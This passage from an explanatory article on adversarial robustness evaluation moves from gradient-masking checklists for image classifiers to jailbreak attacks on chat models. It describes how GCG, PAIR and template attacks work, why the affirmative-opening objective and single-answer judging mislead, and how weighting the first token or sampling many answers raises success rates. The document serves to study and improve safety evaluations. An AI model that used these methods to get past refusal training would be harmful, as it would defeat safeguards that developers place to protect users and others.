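Attack software now includes some fixes. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, explains that the library's own version of PGD returns the best image instead of the last. In the tutorial's example, the model still classifies 60% of images correctly under this attack, but the tutorial warns that the model is less robust than it seems. Returning the best image can't make up for noisy gradients. Other fixes are harder to automate, especially choosing a better objective or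 surrogate for an unusual defence.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a model can pass all six checks and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. An older and widely used checklist shows how easily people forget this. It lists five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack without a budget limit doesn't always succeed.
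- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The researchers who compiled these five signs said that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a model with none of the signs as free of gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. In its designers' tests, it showed none of the five signs.

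Popovic and colleagues compared networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using 10 steps of PGD and five starts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging 25 gradients at every step. These are the results for one version, which adds noise to the network's weights:

| Budget | No noise | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
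| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

At the larger budget, the noise seems to add almost 10 points of robustness, but when the attack averages gradients, the noisy network is 6 points worse than the ordinary one. The same reversal happened in all 16 comparisons, which included a second type of network. Ten steps may be too few to estimate any of these accuracies well, but a longer attack on the noisy networks could only lower their scores further.

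One-step attacks also did worse than 10-step attacks on the noisy networks, so the first sign of masking was absent. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not detect every case.

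## Do the same checks work for attacks on language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer one anyway. Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack produced a harmful answer.

The doubling test still shows whether more steps help. The other checks work less well, because the search moves in jumps and the objective it increases is only loosely related to whether the attack succeeds.

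### Searching by swapping tokens

Tokens are discrete, so an attack can't change them slightly as it can pixel values. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023), adds a short string of tokens to the request and changes one token per step. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then tries a random sample of them on the model and keeps the best.

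*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a 20-token string and a shortlist of 256 replacements for each token. Every step tries 128 swaps, or 2.5% of the 5,120 on the shortlist. If only one of the 5,120 would improve the objective, the attack has a 78% chance of making no progress in ten steps. The incomplete-optimisation indicator would then be zero even though a better string is one swap away. Over 100 steps, the chance of no progress falls to 8%, so the indicator needs a much longer final stretch of steps here than for images.

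Rules that stop a search when it plateaus have the same weakness. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) used a version of GCG that stops when it has found no better candidate for some time, and acknowledges that stopping this way may have made the attack slightly weaker.

The stationarity gap has no direct equivalent for language models, because it relies on a linear approximation that is unreliable for a change as large as a token swap. GCG has to test its candidate swaps for the same reason. There is also no obvious region over which to measure the gap. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a software toolbox for these attacks, notes that language models have no natural counterpart to the perturbation budget, because a realistic attacker can write almost anything.

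Evaluators therefore limit the number of steps, queries or calculations instead. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) say in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most research measures what known attacks can find in a reasonable time, rather than trying to measure the true worst case, which would mean checking that no input produces a harmful answer.

### An objective without a threshold

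Most of these attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed opening, usually a short phrase of agreement. If the opening has T tokens t₁, …, t_T, the attack objective is

(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | the full input, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

This is the average log-probability of the opening's tokens. It is negative and rises towards zero as the opening becomes more likely. Papers usually reverse the sign and minimise the result, so a low loss in a paper corresponds to a high objective here.

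An attack succeeds if a judge, usually another language model, reads the whole answer and decides that it is harmful. Unlike the margin, the attack's objective has no value that separates success from failure. Beyer and colleagues consider it a poor proxy for success, because a model can produce the whole opening and then continue with a safe answer.

The objective can also be low on a model that would answer the request. Beyer and colleagues tested this by giving several models a harmless request for a blog post and measuring how likely each was to begin with the standard opening. The probabilities varied widely, and they were extremely low for many models with extra safety training. Those models may begin their answers differently. An attack that can't raise the objective on such a model has failed to produce one particular phrase, which is weak evidence that the model would refuse.

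### How an average hides the first token

The first token matters most, because a model that starts with a refusal tends to continue with one. An average over the whole opening can hide a bad first token. Here are two candidate strings for an opening of ten tokens:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each of the other nine | 0.95 | 0.55 |
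| Log-probability of the first token | −3.91 | −0.51 |
| Log-probability of each of the other nine | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Average over all ten | −0.44 | −0.59 |

The attack ranks A above B, although with A the model would begin with the intended token only 2% of the time. The nine high probabilities apply only if the earlier tokens of the opening are in place, so they don't help if the answer starts with an apology. With B, the intended first token is the most likely, and the model may then comply in different words.

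An average log-probability close enough to zero does guarantee that the first token is likely. No log-probability is above zero, so the first token's can't be lower than the total for all ten tokens. The average guarantees the first token a probability above 50% only if it is above −ln(2)/10, or about −0.07. Candidate A's average of −0.44 guarantees only 1.3%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by plotting the first token's log-probability separately.

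Two papers from 2024 found this pattern in real attacks. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) plotted every candidate from a GCG run on one request to Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. Candidates with a higher objective were more likely to succeed, but some of the highest failed and many lower ones worked. When a candidate with a high objective failed, the first token was much less likely than the rest.

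They then compared two ways of judging the candidates on 30 requests. Judging only the candidate with the highest objective gave 6 successes, while judging every candidate gave 23. The attack found an average of about 12,300 successful strings for each request it broke. Judging every candidate also gives the judge far more chances to make a mistake, so the real improvement may be smaller.

In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps and measured the success rates of 50 candidates every 25 steps. Neither the most successful candidate overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the highest objective. Their own attack gives the first few tokens more weight.

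Some work still ranks attacks by the objective alone. *Claudini* (2026) describes an automated search for new attack algorithms that make the target text as likely as possible. This is a fair test of how well an algorithm optimises, but a better optimiser doesn't necessarily produce more harmful answers.

### Curves and success rates in 2026

In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) plotted the objective over 150 steps of GCG and compared it with judged success. They used versions of two Llama models that can answer from an intermediate layer to save computation. They attacked each model at three intermediate layers and at full depth, using 50 requests from each of two test sets.

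On the Llama 3 version, the objective helped distinguish layer 15 from full depth. It stayed clearly lowest at layer 15, where the attack succeeded on 4% of requests from one test set and 2% from the other, compared with 28% on both at full depth. But the curves for layer 18, layer 21 and full depth were closer together, even though success rates on the second test set were 0%, 12% and 28%, respectively.

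On the Llama 2 version, all four curves settled into a narrow band after about 50 steps, and success rates on the first test set ranged from 36% to 44%. The curves don't show how many requests the attack had succeeded on, though an evaluator could take them as a sign that the search had finished.

*Snare* (2026) describes a more extreme case, using a defence designed to frustrate this kind of search. More steps kept improving the attack's objective, but its success rate stayed at 0.0%, so the doubling test would find no change in success while the search was still making progress. Both results are little evidence of how an attack with a different objective would do, because a defence can stop this one by breaking the link between the opening and a harmful answer.

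Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, don't plot the curves, but their results reveal roughly when the objective peaked. They ran GCG for 250 steps on three models and judged only the candidate with the highest objective. They then reduced the credit for a success according to when that candidate appeared. If it appeared at step K of N, the success counts as

1 − 0.2 · (K/N)².

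On Vicuna, this reduced the success rate from 54% to 45.33%, a relative drop of about 16%, so the average of (K/N)² must be about 0.80. The same calculation gives averages of about 0.75 and 0.76 for the other two models. Successful runs must therefore have reached their highest objective, on average, between steps 185 and 225.

Menon and Cheng say the best string can often be found early, but judging by these numbers, many searches were still improving late in the run. A longer run would not necessarily have broken more requests because, as they point out, the candidate with the highest objective may still fail.

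### The same attack with different results

Small differences in software can change both the curve and the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on 100 requests to Llama 3.1, changing one detail at a time:

| Change from the reference version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template for formatting the conversation instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Weaker filter for impossible token sequences | 78% |
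| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored with 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | 47% |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance. Beyer and colleagues note that if an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to explain by chance.

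They also found a mistake that is almost invisible in the generated text. Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token, which software removes before displaying the answer. The mistake is leaving this token out of the target opening. The attack then has to make the model skip the token, which is much harder than changing an ordinary word. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests with the mistake and 91% without it.

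The correct version's loss also quickly fell to less than half the faulty version's. But an evaluator with only the faulty version would have nothing to compare its curve with. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with the target token by token.

A search can also converge on an input that no user could enter. Software splits typed text into tokens by fixed rules, and some token sequences cannot come from any text. In 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM*'s filter rejected 2% more candidates as impossible than existing filters did, and at least one such candidate appeared in 94% of the runs. As with attacks on a surrogate, the objective may be high while the attack is useless against the real system.

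All this makes published results hard to compare. *Sockpuppetting* collects success rates for GCG on the same Llama 2 model and the same set of requests that range from 23.7% to 88%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report how an attack's success rate varies with its settings, instead of the rate for a single configuration.

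The amount of computation also varies. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request. Beyer and colleagues say that papers usually report one setting without showing how success depends on the amount of computation. They recommend comparing attacks that use the same amount of computation or reach the same success rate.

### Judging every step

Most attack software evaluates only the last candidate or the one with the highest objective value. In image attacks, returning the best candidate instead of the last fixes a common fault. This is not enough for attacks on language models, because the candidate with the highest objective value may not be the one that works.

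*AdversariaLLM* avoids this by sending the current string to the model at every step and judging the answer. This produces a success curve that doesn't depend on the objective. The toolbox reports cumulative success, which counts a request as broken if any answer so far was harmful. An example with four requests shows how this differs from success at a single step:

| Request | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | Step 250 |
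|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Success at this step | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Cumulative success | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

An evaluator who judges only step 250 reports 25%, while one who judges every step reports 75%. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how often the final string works and the second measures how often the attack produced a harmful answer at any step.

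Cumulative success can never fall, so a safe answer that the judge wrongly marks as harmful stays in the count as a success. If the judge makes this mistake on 0.1% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, 250 safe answers have a 22% chance of producing at least one false success. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 92%. The mistakes are probably not independent, because strings from neighbouring steps are similar, but a slowly rising curve can still be partly due to them.

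It is easy to verify that an image attack succeeded, but when an imperfect judge scores attacks on a language model, running more steps can make the model look less safe than it is. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for the judge's error rate and checking at least a small sample of answers by hand.

### Success against computation

A step can take more computation in one attack than in another, so plotting success against steps doesn't compare them fairly. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the average number of calculations per request. They tested three attacks on ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG; PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each refusal; and JailBroken, which tries a randomly chosen template at each step.

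Each attack had at most ten steps. These are some of the results for 200 requests, averaged over ten runs, with computation in trillions of operations:

| Model | GCG success | Computation for 50% success with GCG | JailBroken success | Computation for 50% success with JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | not reached | 86% | 21 |
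| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189 | 83% | 25 |

The ranking of the last two models depends on the attack. SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was slightly harder to break than the ordinary version with templates but much easier with GCG. Under PAIR, the two curves cross, with SafeRL resisting worse than the ordinary version when the attacker had little computation but better when it had more. An evaluator who stopped before the crossing would have ranked the two models wrongly for an attacker with more computation.

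Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues present this as strong protection against compute-intensive attacks, but most of the increase comes from each step taking more computation on a larger model. By their formula, leaving out the judge, one step takes about 13 trillion operations on the small model and 180 trillion on the large one, a 14-fold difference. The number of steps therefore rose by only about 40%.

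The GCG curves end too early to show whether the attack had converged. If each step changes one token, ten steps can't replace more than half of a 20-token string, much as a few small PGD steps can't cross the perturbation budget. Other evaluations use 150 to 1,000 steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues list larger budgets as future work.

The plateau they describe is in a transferred attack, where they optimised strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tested them on the larger Qwen3-8B. Success on the larger model rose quickly and then levelled off, reaching 15% after ten steps. They conclude that the quality of the strings and the larger model's robustness limit success, not the amount of computation. That may be right for these strings, but the plateau doesn't rule out a later rise, or a higher success rate with a better surrogate model. Some of the other curves must also flatten because the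 attack already succeeds on almost every request.

### What a plateau means when answers vary

Chat models normally sample each token according to its probability, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Many evaluations remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, which gives one fixed answer per input. A flat success curve may then mean only that the most likely answer has not changed.

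Suppose a string has a 4% chance of producing a harmful answer at step 50 and 6% at step 250. The most likely answer could be a refusal both times, so the success curve would stay at zero. If the evaluator sampled 50 random answers instead, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 87% at step 50 and 95% at step 250. Most of the risk would already be present at step 50, but the curve wouldn't show it because the evaluator checked only the most likely answer.

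Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured this effect with five attacks on four models, using 100 requests. They left each search unchanged, stored the candidate from every step, and generated many answers to each candidate. Shifting some computation from the search to generating answers, while keeping the total the same, raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. GCG usually generates only one answer, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation.

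They also found that many common search methods hardly changed how harmful the answers were. In such cases, much of the success that an evaluator credits to the search may come from asking repeatedly. To test this, the evaluator can send the original request, without any search, as many times as the attack queries the model and compare the two success rates.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran an experiment of this kind on Llama 2 with 50 unchanged requests. With one answer per request, none of the three judging methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, a method that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language-model judge counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the language-model judge against human labels, so its count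 of 25 may also include mistakes.

The choice of judge matters even without repeated answers. In the same study, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 34% when judged by refusal phrases, 18% by the language-model judge and 4% by a classifier trained on human preferences. Running the attack for more steps would not show which of these rates is right.

An evaluator can plot an attack's success rate on a language model against the number of search steps or against the number of answers sampled per attack string. Either curve can flatten while the other is still rising. The second has no ceiling below 100%, because any request with a small but fixed chance of a harmful answer will eventually produce one. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of answers sampled per string along with the success rate.
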